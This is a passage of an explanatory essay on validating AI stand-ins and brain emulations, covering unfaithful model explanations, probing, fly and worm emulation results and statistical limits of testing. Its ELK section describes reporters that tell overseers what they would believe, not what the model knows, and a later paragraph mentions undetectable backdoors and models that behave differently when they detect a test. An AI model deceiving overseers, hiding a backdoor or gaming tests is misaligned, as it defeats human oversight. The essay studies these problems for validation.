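Some researchers use a stand-in's explanations to support the claim that it represents people well. As an example, Hullman and colleagues cite a study of trust games by Xie and colleagues, which examined whether language models' stated beliefs and intentions fitted their decisions. Hullman and colleagues urge caution because psychologists have spent years learning how people's explanations go wrong, but models' explanations may go wrong in different ways.

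Language models have also learned from many human explanations, so they can write a plausible reason for almost any answer. The woman's twin could defend a vote against the tax by citing her commute, and a vote for it by citing her children's asthma. Suppose a twin is right 70% of the time, and its explanation sounds convincing for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise the researcher's confidence in the answer only from 70% to 71% (0.665/0.935).

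*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) describes a study in which people responded to product ideas and explained their responses. The researchers coded which considerations in each explanation counted for or against the product, then used these codes to predict the responses. People's own reasons gave the best predictions, while reasons from a language model often made the predictions worse. The model tended to repeat the selling points in the product description, even for people who had rejected them. For example, one person doubted that plant-based ingredients could give enough protection, but a simulated reason might count the natural ingredients in the product's favor.

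*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found a different mismatch, in the reasons people and GPT gave for preferring one of two designs. People often pointed to specific differences, such as whether an element was on the left or the right, while GPT often cited general qualities such as clarity.

A stand-in's statements may not even predict its own behaviour. In simulations of trust, *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compared models' predictions about people with their behaviour when they then role-played those people. The behaviour was systematically inconsistent with the predictions, even when the predictions were plausible.

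*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) used poker to find where the link between stated reasoning and action breaks. Its language-model players nearly always acted on their stated conclusions, but their stated reasoning supported those conclusions less reliably. Checking only that actions matched conclusions would therefore have missed the problem. The paper conjectures that something similar happens in social simulations, where an agent might describe its assigned character accurately but behave in a generic, cautious way.

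People's own explanations are an imperfect standard, as the shoppers who chose between identical stockings showed. If the woman misunderstands why she opposes the tax and her twin gives the same mistaken reason, the twin accurately reproduces what she would say about herself. That could be what a researcher who studies public debate needs, but it isn't evidence of what led either of them to oppose the tax.

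### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

When a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which a researcher who has the model's weights can record. To test whether the activations contain information about a person's dependence on a car, she could give the model 1,000 interviews and record the activations for each. She would use 800 of the interviews to fit a simple formula that predicts car dependence from the activations. If the formula also works on the other 200, the activations contain that information. This method is called probing, and the formula is called a probe.

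A successful probe is limited evidence of how the model reaches its answers. The interviews mention cars, so the activations would probably hold some trace of them anyway. The model may also encode the fact that someone depends on a car without using it to answer a question about fuel tax. And if the probe's formula is complicated enough, the probe may work out the answer itself from raw traces of the text. To guard against this, researchers often fit the same kind of probe to a model with random weights and see how well it does without anything the model has learned.

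To show that the model uses the information, the researcher has to change that information inside the model. She could alter the activations so that the probe's output becomes "doesn't depend on a car", leave the interview as it is, and see whether the answer about the tax changes. Kenneth Li and colleagues did something similar in 2022 with a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could use probes to recover the positions of the pieces from the model's activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal in that position.

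Such an experiment gives stronger evidence than a probe alone, but it also needs controls. Altering the activations may disturb other information, so the researcher should check that random changes of the same size don't have the same effect. If the answer stays the same, the model may also have stored the fact somewhere the researcher didn't alter. If the twin does use the woman's car dependence, the researcher still has to check whether it gives this fact as much weight as the woman does.

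Inspection can reveal information missing from a written explanation. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into the words they most resemble, to trace concepts related to a hint even when the hint did not appear in the chain of thought. They needed a separate causal test to find out whether the hint affected the answer through the written reasoning.

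### Centaur and brain scans

Binz and colleagues used probes to compare Centaur, their model of human choices, with the human brain. They recorded Centaur's activations as it processed a task, then used them to predict the brain activity of people who had done the same task in a scanner. They did the same with Llama, the model they built Centaur from. If Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's, training on human choices had made the model's internal states more informative about human brains.

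In one analysis, 94 people each made 300 choices in a game with a cover story that Centaur had not seen in training. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each person and brain region on two blocks of scans and tested it on a third. Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama at every layer they examined, and a conventional psychological model did much worse than either.

One possible explanation, which Binz and colleagues mention, is that Centaur was simply better at predicting which key a person would press. Its predictions were most accurate for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants responded with that hand. If this explanation is right, the scans partly repeat what the behavioural tests had already shown.

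The other analysis used scans of five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences, such as "That is such a beautiful picture!" Averaged across layers, Centaur's correlation with brain activity was 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013). The difference wasn't statistically significant at any single layer.

For a sense of scale, if Llama's correlation were 0.400 and Centaur's were 0.407, Llama would explain 16.0% of the variation in brain activity and Centaur 16.6% (the squares of the correlations). The interval only just excludes zero, and it may be too narrow because standard methods for combining estimates assume that they are independent. These estimates came from layers of the same model and scans of the same five people.

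In the second analysis, Binz and colleagues wanted only to show that fine-tuning on experiments hadn't damaged the match between the model and the brain in an unrelated setting. The result supports that well enough, but it gives hardly any support to the idea that Centaur processes sentences as people do. Most of whatever match there was came from Llama, which had no special training on human choices.

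### The diamond and the camera

Probing is easiest when researchers know the right answer for many examples. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model whose internal state contains information that its human supervisors lack. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It controls a complicated set of traps and predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

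Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera lens. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the system has to represent the photograph somehow. Its developers therefore want to add a reporter, a part that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer.

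Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the relevant information in the system's internal state and puts it into words. The human simulator predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens in the vault | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
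| A trap stops the thief | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The thief carries the diamond out in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The thief leaves a photograph with the tape showing | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The thief leaves a perfect photograph | Safe | Gone | Safe |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters get them right. The reporters differ only on the last case, which a person would wrongly label "safe". Training on that label would penalise the direct translator for its correct answer. The human simulator gets this case wrong because it has perfect fidelity to the viewer.

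Developers who train a stand-in to explain itself face the same difficulty. If they reward explanations that raters find believable, the model may learn to give believable reasons whether or not they are its actual reasons.

### Attempts to tell the two reporters apart

One proposal uses a labeller who knows more than the viewers. A skilled operator steals the diamond herself, fools everyone watching, and labels the case "gone". A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer gets this case wrong. But Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that the reporter could learn to simulate the operator instead. It would then be right about every trick she can think of, but still wrong about any that would fool her.

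The hint test for explanations uses the same strategy and has the same weakness. Young knew a hint had been added, but someone reading only the explanation would not. A model could learn to acknowledge the kinds of hints researchers plant and still leave out other influences.

Developers could also favour simpler reporters, since the direct translator may be simpler than the human simulator. The guarding system has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator may only need to look this up, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's whole chain of inference. But if the system represents the vault atom by atom, the translator has to identify which atoms make up the diamond, and simulating a person might be easier.

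A third approach uses the fact that the human simulator can answer from the predicted video alone, without the rest of the system's state. Astral Codex Ten compares this to secretly giving a Chinese translator a recording in Japanese. If the translation is as fluent as ever, the translator is making it up. Similarly, developers could change the guarding system's internal workings and distrust any reporter that keeps answering as before.

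A related idea is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the system's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator could use the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that fit the video. Its answers would then change with the state without reporting what the state represents.

*ELK Proposal* suggests making the system do part of its thinking through a simulated human, to give it an incentive to put what it represents into human terms. Evan Hubinger also found a counterexample to this. The system could send pictures from imaginary extra cameras to the simulated human, which would be useful in training, but some later trick could fool those cameras. *ELK Proposal* estimates a 90% chance that every simple design has counterexamples.

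These objections show only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case. For today's stand-ins, tests with facts hidden from the labellers still seem worthwhile, because a reporter that fails them can't be trusted.

### Replacing the opaque model with a readable one

Researchers can sometimes use an opaque model to find a simpler one that people can understand. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had rated each product as good or bad.

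The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' choices. One explanation was that people chose the product with more good ratings and used the most reliable expert's rating to break a tie. The researchers turned this hypothesis into a formula and scored it by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. The formula scored 181.7, which was better than the three strategies in the original study but far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

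The next step used a method called scientific regret minimisation. A simple model makes some errors because people's choices are noisy, which no model could avoid, and others because it misses patterns. If a powerful opaque model predicts a choice well and the simple model doesn't, the simple model has probably missed a pattern. Binz and colleagues therefore looked at the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the formula did. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it.

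They replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of two scores. The first counts the good ratings. The second gives 1 point for a good rating from the most reliable expert, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for good ratings from the next three. Suppose product A has a good rating from only the most reliable expert, and product B from only the two least reliable. The first score is 1 for A and 2 for B, and the second is 1 for A and 0.375 for B. For someone who puts 30% of the weight on the first score and 70% on the second, A gets 1.00 and B gets 0.86, so the model predicts A. If all three other experts rate B good, B gets 1.51 and the model predicts B.

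The new model's AIC was 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's 72.5, though the difference is too small to matter. Anyone can follow how the model gets from the ratings to its prediction, so users no longer need Centaur for this task. The agreement with Centaur doesn't prove that people average two scores in their heads, since other formulas might fit as well.

The evidence also comes from fewer than 100 people, and Binz and colleagues appear to have scored the new model on the same choices they had used to improve it. The AIC penalises extra parameters, but it doesn't correct for a search through the errors. Testing the formula on new participants would show how much of its advantage remains.

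This method works best when the inputs are few and clear, as they were with eight ratings. A two-hour interview contains thousands of details that might affect a vote on a fuel tax, and a formula using them all would be hard to read. Even so, researchers should try simpler models before accepting an opaque one, since the ridge regression outperformed digital twins on survey data.

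## How would an emulation of a particular brain be validated?

A brain emulation would keep as much detail as its builders could measure, unlike a readable formula that replaces an opaque model. They would preserve a brain, slice it, image the slices with an electron microscope, trace the neurons and their connections, and run the resulting network on a computer. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest piece of human brain scanned finely enough is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

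Zanichelli and colleagues compare an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the language model will probably make something up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. They call the diary model a simulation because it reproduces only a person's outputs, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail.

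The developers of an emulation could look up the strength of any connection in it and still not know why the emulated person opposes a fuel tax. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an early roadmap for the field, present this as a convenience, because builders need to know the parts and how they interact but not how they produce intelligence. It is a drawback for validation, however, because checking the parts can't show that the whole works. Every measured connection might be right while the emulation fails because it lacks something nobody measured.

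### Levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom list several things that success could mean.

| Level | What the builders have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1a, 1b | A list of the brain's parts and how they interact; a complete scan |
| 2 | A database that links each scanned part to a part of the model |
| 3 | Activity typical of a brain of that species, such as sleep or waking |
| 4 | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
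| 5 | Activity closer to that of the original brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Acceptance in a social role, and at the limit, by people who know the original |
| 6b | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Survival of the original person |

Researchers can check levels 1 and 2 against the tissue, and levels 3 and 4 by comparing the emulation with any healthy member of the species. Level 5 requires data from the individual. An emulation that votes on behalf of the woman from the interview would have to reach level 5, because a level 4 emulation would behave like a person but perhaps not like her. Sandberg and Bostrom largely set aside level 6 because its criteria are philosophical or hard to test.

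They also assume that builders can ignore everything below some level of detail without changing how the brain functions. Most experts at their 2007 workshop put that level somewhere between the firing of neurons and the chemistry inside them. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the question as open. If an emulation fails a test, its builders may therefore not know whether they traced a connection wrongly or left out a kind of detail that matters.

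### What worm models have reproduced

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe three recent attempts to model it.

OpenWorm, which began in 2011, simulates the worm's neurons and body and compares the simulated crawling with that of real worms. Electrical measurements exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores that carry current into and out of a neuron), so the developers inferred other values from different species. The model can crawl, but it can't yet learn or find its way to food.

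BAAIWorm (2024) models 136 neurons in much more detail. Its developers checked five of these against electrical recordings, inferred the parameters of the others from neurons with similar functions, and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The correlations between pairs of neurons then had a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the developers had tuned the model to reproduce observed activity, this figure seems to measure fit more than predictive accuracy. The simulated worm also moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag, which is the only behaviour the developers have modelled.

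The third approach, by Simeon and colleagues (2024), uses recordings of activity without the wiring. They trained neural networks on the first half of each recording from 284 worms and tested them on the second half. The best networks predicted activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Although these networks aren't emulations, they are a useful baseline, because an emulation that predicts activity less well has gained little from the wiring.

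A wiring diagram alone may not be enough to emulate a brain. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in live worms and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often spread differently from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. No current worm simulation includes neuropeptides, the most important family of these chemicals. Wiring also varies between worms, with up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections differing between two worms of the same age. The 1986 diagram combined several animals, so a model built from it has no single original worm to test it against at level 5.

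### A fruit fly's brain

Models of the fruit fly have produced much better evidence. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each neuron adds its incoming signals to a total that leaks away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers took the number of connections between neurons from a scan, and used an AI system's predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. They took the threshold and most other properties from earlier studies and used the same values for every neuron.

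The researchers fitted only one number, the strength of a single connection. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, they set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum. MN9 helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, so the real test is whether it predicts what other neurons do.

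Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in live flies and checked whether each type made the fly extend its proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%, but would have missed all 14 types that cause extension, 10 of which the model identified.

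Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% held, or 84% excluding the 106 from this experiment. The model's success depends on the scan. When the researchers randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas they did so in every simulation with the real wiring.

The most impressive predictions are those that the fitting could hardly have built in. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to mild salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress the proboscis response, though not when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both parts. In a separate grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell through 103 and 78 synapses. From those counts, one would expect both groups to activate the cell. The model predicted that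 only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from live flies confirmed this.

Neurons in the model are silent until something activates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. An inhibitory neuron may therefore have nothing to inhibit, which probably explains why the model failed to identify one inhibitory type that extends the proboscis. The model also leaves out neuropeptides and the direct electrical links between neurons, and Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly wherever these matter.

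The live flies used in the tests were different from the scanned fly, whose brain had already been sliced. The tests therefore support the model as a partial account of feeding and grooming in fruit flies in general. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even genetically identical flies have lasting quirks, such as a tendency to turn left. These experiments could not show whether the model had the quirks of the scanned fly.

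### Flies in virtual bodies

In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, announced that it had connected this brain model to a simulated body that walks, grooms and feeds. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon hadn't released the only new part, the connection to the body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gave the brain model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the result of the experiment with 106 types of neuron, but the overall figure is 91%.

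Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains how the brain model is connected to the virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, software turns events in the virtual world into input for the model's sensory neurons, with a second model supplying the visual input. The software then reads a few output neurons that control turning, forward speed and the proboscis. Other software turns these general commands into body movements. Realistic leg movements are therefore weak evidence about the brain model, which sets only the fly's direction and speed.

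Other researchers have released the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries signals to the body. By September 2026, people were using it to make videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), replied that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly playing Beat Saber had trained on one piece of music, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring, which can learn a game whatever the wiring is like. If the fly plays just as well after researchers shuffle the connections and retrain the controller, the real wiring contributed nothing to its performance.

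### Tissue with a known answer

When a model of real brain tissue fails, its builders usually can't look up the right answer, because nobody knows every property of the tissue. To get round this, the Carboncopies Foundation's Brain Emulation Challenge simulates a piece of brain tissue whose connections and activity are completely known, then generates artificial scans of it. Researchers try to reconstruct the network from those scans, and the organisers compare the result with the simulated tissue.

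The comparison has to cover activity as well as structure, because two reconstructions can find the same share of connections and behave very differently. Suppose each finds 95% of the 1,000 connections in a piece of tissue. If the 50 that one misses are scattered at random, it may behave almost like the original. If the 50 that the other misses all come from inhibitory neurons, activity may spread unchecked, as in a seizure, which would make it useless as an emulation.

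According to the Carboncopies Foundation, this approach can reveal where and why a method fails. For instance, organisers could blur the artificial scans slightly and see whether the errors come from tracing the neurons or from estimating the strengths of their connections. The foundation considers the strength estimates especially hard to evaluate without a known answer.

A reconstruction method that works on simulated tissue may still fail on real tissue, because the simulation contains only what its designers put in. If they leave out neuropeptides, a method that ignores neuropeptides can still get a perfect score. The challenge is therefore more useful for ruling out methods than for showing that they work.

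### Why a perfect copy would still diverge

Another advantage of simulated tissue is that researchers can run the original as often as they like. Even two runs of the same brain would soon differ. Sandberg and Bostrom note that networks of just three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two runs keep growing.

Suppose the difference between an emulation and its original starts at one millionth of the normal level of activity and doubles every 50 milliseconds. After 20 doublings, or one second, the difference is as large as the activity itself. An emulation a thousand times more precise would stay close for only half a second longer, since ten doublings multiply a difference by about a thousand. No realistic improvement in scanning would therefore let an emulation match its original spike for spike over a whole day.

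Real brains are noisy, and the original wouldn't have repeated its own day exactly, so an emulation doesn't have to match the original's behaviour exactly either. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, that the emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Its behaviour is then practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

The errors must also not all be in the same direction. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 equally strong inputs, each of which varies randomly and independently by about 10%. These variations mostly cancel, so the total varies by only about 0.1%. If the scan makes every input 1% too strong, each error is well below the normal variation in that input, but the total is also 1% too high, which is ten times its normal variation.

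### Comparing distributions of behaviour

An emulation should therefore differ from its original about as much as the original differs from itself. A smaller difference is not necessarily better, because an emulation can achieve it by leaving out the original's variation. For example, if a fly spends 40%, 50% or 60% of each day walking, with equal probability, two of its days differ by 8.9 percentage points on average (counting the one time in three when they are the same). An emulation that walks exactly 50% of the time every day differs from the fly by only 6.7 points on average.

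Statisticians can correct for this with energy distance. They double the average difference between the emulation and the original, then subtract the average difference between two days of the original and the same average for the emulation. If both vary in the same way, the result is zero.

| Compared with the original fly | Daily walking (%) | Average difference from original | Average difference from itself | Energy distance |
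|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect emulation | 40, 50 or 60 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Emulation that never varies | 50 | 6.7 | 0 | 4.4 |
| A different fly | 60, 70 or 80 | 20.0 | 8.9 | 22.2 |

The last row matters for level 5. If most flies had nearly the same habits, an emulation could score close to zero without capturing anything specific to the fly it copies. Researchers should therefore choose behaviour that differs much more between individuals than it varies from test to test in the same individual, such as a lasting preference for turning left.

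Walking time alone is also a crude measure, because a fly that walks for twelve hours and then rests for twelve has the same total as one that switches between the two every minute. A fuller comparison would include how often one behaviour follows another, and how the fly reacts when researchers change the light or switch on particular neurons. With real animals, the estimates would need many days of data, because a few days can look similar or different by chance.

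Learning further complicates the comparison. If the original fly finds food on the left the day after the scan and the emulation doesn't, the two may later turn differently even if the emulation is accurate. A fair test requires giving both the same experiences or comparing only their behaviour soon after the scan.

### Tests recorded before the scan

Most of these comparisons are impossible after a brain is scanned, because scanning at this resolution destroys the tissue. If the woman from the interview chose to have an emulation made, nobody could question her afterwards. But its developers could prepare before the scan, unlike the family of a patient who falls into a coma without warning.

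Zanichelli and colleagues recommend recording an animal's brain activity while it is alive and then scanning the same brain. Developers can use some of the recordings to help set the emulation's parameters, but they have to reserve others as a benchmark. Such matched recordings and scans are very rare. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. In people, recordings cover only small patches of the brain and are made during medical treatment, so most of the evidence for a person's emulation would have to come from behaviour.

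In the months before her scan, the woman could answer several hundred questions, answering some more than once to show how consistent she is. She could also play card games, solve puzzles, and do simple tasks when rested and when tired. An independent organisation would keep the results from the developers.

The emulation should remember the tests the person took before her scan. If she said on Tuesday that she opposed the fuel tax and was scanned on Friday, the emulation might say "against" only because it remembered her answer. That would show that its memory works, but not that it decides as she would. Reaction times and moves in hundreds of card games are more useful, because hardly anyone could remember them well enough to repeat them. Where memory matters, the time between her own two tests should match the time between her last test and the scan.

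In a separate test of old memories, her sister could write down 50 events from their childhood that appear in no diary, photograph or message, and mix them with 50 plausible inventions. The woman wouldn't see the list before the scan. A language model trained on her records would mostly be guessing and should get about 50 of the 100 right. If the emulation got 80 right, it would almost certainly have access to memories that aren't in the records. The test wouldn't show whether it weighs those memories as she did.

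The number of tests is limited because nobody can obtain her answers to new questions. Once the developers open some results and adjust the emulation to match, those results are no longer an independent check. They should open the results in batches and keep the last batch for testing the final version.

### Would her friends recognise her?

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised Turing test as the limiting case of level 6a. In this test, people who know someone well try to tell whether responses come from that person or from the emulation. If the scan is destructive, the person's responses must be recorded beforehand. Friends could then read pairs of answers to the same question, one from the person and one from the emulation, and pick the one they think is the person's.

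A small test of this kind can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a friend can pick the right answer 70% of the time and judges 20 pairs. If the organisers require at least 15 correct answers to rule out guessing, she will fall short about 58% of the time, and it would then be misleading to report that she "couldn't tell the difference".

An ordinary conversation with the emulation would be even weaker evidence. Friends who have just lost someone may want to believe she is still there, and may blame any oddities on the shock of waking up in a computer. Each of them also knows only part of her life, so a colleague might recognise her jokes but not know how she would vote.

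Their judgement would be stronger evidence if they also spoke to a decoy, such as a language model trained on her messages, without knowing which was which. If they accepted the decoy as often as the emulation, their recognition would be no evidence that the brain scan had preserved anything beyond what her messages contained.

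## What can no test of outputs establish?

An emulation could pass every test its developers set aside before the scan and still give a wrong answer the next day. So could any other stand-in, because a tester sees only the answers to the questions she asked. She has to make assumptions to conclude anything about other questions, and some conclusions people would like to draw don't follow from any number of correct answers.

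### What a clean test leaves open

A council uses a stand-in for a tax expert to answer the public's questions about who owes the fuel tax. An accountant draws 300 of these questions at random and finds every answer correct. If the stand-in got 1% of all such questions wrong, the chance of 300 correct answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The accountant can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

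After n tests without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate p is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. To lower the bound to one in a million, the council would need about 3 million error-free tests, each marked by somebody who knows the right answer.

A stand-in that is good enough can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half of what the council allows, it will get all 300 questions right only 22% of the time. A test that tolerates a few errors has to be larger. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with testing AI systems for defined conditions of use, gives a formula for the number of tests needed. By that formula, the council would need about 770 random tests to show that such a stand-in meets the 1% limit. For a limit of one in a million, it would need about 7.7 million.

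These bounds work better for claims about correctness than for claims about fidelity. People don't always give the same answer when asked again, so even an excellent digital twin would seldom match a person on 300 opinions in a row.

Audits of finished work have the same limits. Suppose the stand-in decides 10,000 applications for exemption from the tax, and an official checks 200 of them at random. If all 200 are right, about 150 of the 10,000 could still be wrong. Each wrong decision has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the audit would miss all 150 about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the only wrong decision exempts the city's largest haulage company, the audit has a 98% chance of missing it.

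The official could do better by reading every decision above a certain sum and sampling the rest, as long as she can tell in advance which decisions matter. The problem doesn't arise when answers come with certificates, because checking each answer takes so little work that someone can check them all.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

Developers can often fix a type of failure once they have seen it, so they may care more about the types they haven't seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a version of an old problem, in which a naturalist who has recorded many animals wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species she hasn't seen.

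In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published the classic estimate of the chance that the next record will be of a new species. It is the share of existing records that belong to species seen exactly once. Suppose 1,000 test conversations with simulated residents contain 30 failures. In 18 of them a resident invents a bus route, and each of the other 12 is a type of failure seen only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation will contain a new type of failure is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. Any of the 1,000 conversations might have come last, and 12 of them would have shown a new type of failure if they had.

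A developer who recalculates this figure after every conversation, and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough, will tend to stop during a lucky run. Li and colleagues therefore construct an upper bound that holds at every point in the testing simultaneously, with a probability the developer chooses, so she can check it as often as she likes and stop at any time. On records of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than one from Good's method with a correction for repeated looks. They also extend it to tests whose mix of tasks differs from the mix in actual use, and to failures labelled by an imperfect automatic judge.

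The bound limits how often new failures will occur but not how bad they will be. Using it also requires someone who can recognise a failure. An invented bus route is easy to recognise, but if a twin gives a sensible opinion that the woman from the interview doesn't hold, nobody can tell from the output that the twin has failed.

### Rare inputs and changed conditions

A stand-in can have a low average error rate and still always fail certain people. If 1% of the questions about the fuel tax come from drivers of vans adapted for wheelchairs, the stand-in could get all of those questions wrong and still be right 99% of the time. The council could test it on 300 questions from these drivers alone, but only if somebody has thought of this group.

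Conditions can also change after the test. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of a face-recognition system that works well until people start wearing surgical masks. According to *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), past success is a reason to expect future success only if the new conditions are relevantly similar to the old ones, and judging this takes background knowledge about which conditions affect performance. Weather forecasters can draw on physics for much of that knowledge. The council has no comparable theory for judging whether twins built from last year's interviews will still answer like their owners after a month of petrol shortages, and it can't judge this from the twins' scores last year either.

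Random tests offer less protection when somebody wants the stand-in to fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that no efficient test of outputs alone can distinguish certain deliberately altered models from clean ones. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

Testing is still worthwhile, but this is a reason to also find out who trained a model and who has had access to it since. A bribed official would pass a competence exam too, so cities have rules about gifts as well as exams.

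### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that for every non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. This theorem is the usual reason it may seem that mathematics forbids any certainty about what a program will do.

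No checker can determine, for every program, whether it would answer "against" when asked about the fuel tax. Suppose one could, and someone wants to know whether an unrelated program M will ever finish running. She writes a new program that first runs M, discards the result, and then answers "against" to every question. The new program answers "against" if M finishes and never answers if M runs for ever, so she could use the checker to find out whether M finishes. But Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The same construction, with small changes, works for other non-trivial properties of a program's behaviour.

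Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that correctly answers "yes" or "no" for every possible program. We can still prove that particular programs have the property. The proof is easy for a program that consists of the single instruction "answer 'against'", and engineers prove properties of much larger programs. A checker can also avoid ever giving a wrong verdict if it is allowed to answer "can't tell".

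It also doesn't apply when the inputs are limited and the program always finishes within a known time, because one could in principle try every input. A language model with fixed limits on how much text it reads and writes is such a program. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 fragments. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) cites John Symons and Jack Horner, who argue similarly that nobody could test every possible path through ordinary software in any human timescale.

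The checker in Rice's theorem has the program's full text. A tester who sees only outputs is worse off for a simpler reason. For any finite list of questions and answers, some other program gives all the same answers but answers the next question differently. Random sampling can support a statement about the program's answers on average, but it can't give certainty about the next one.

Proving that a twin is faithful would also require a precise statement of what faithfulness means. "Never grants an exemption to a company" is precise enough to prove, but nobody can state "always answers as the woman would" that precisely without already knowing her answers.

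### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation of limited length, such as an hour. Its programmers have written in advance a sensible reply to everything its partner might type, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the machine looks up the conversation in a table and prints the reply stored there. If the programmers knew all the answers a particular person would give, they could model the replies on that person.

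If the table holds what the woman would have said at each point, no typed conversation within the time limit could distinguish the machine from her. But the machine doesn't think about commuting or taxes, or work anything out. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it, and that the only intelligence this machine shows is its programmers'.

A common reply is that nobody could build the table, which seems right about real machines. If the woman's questioner can choose among 1,000 messages at each turn, covering every conversation in which the questioner sends 20 messages takes 10⁶⁰ entries, several billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Any machine that fits in a building and converses well on unexpected subjects must therefore use a process that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations. This makes good answers to many new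 questions some evidence against pure memorisation. But many processes meet that requirement, and the woman's is only one of them. Centaur, for example, predicted some choices from little more than the sequence of keys.

Whether it matters that Block's machine doesn't reason depends on what someone wants from it. A pollster could use its table to find out how the woman would vote, and it would be a better digital twin than any made so far. The lack of reasoning wouldn't make the table less useful to him, as long as he stayed within the conversations it covers.

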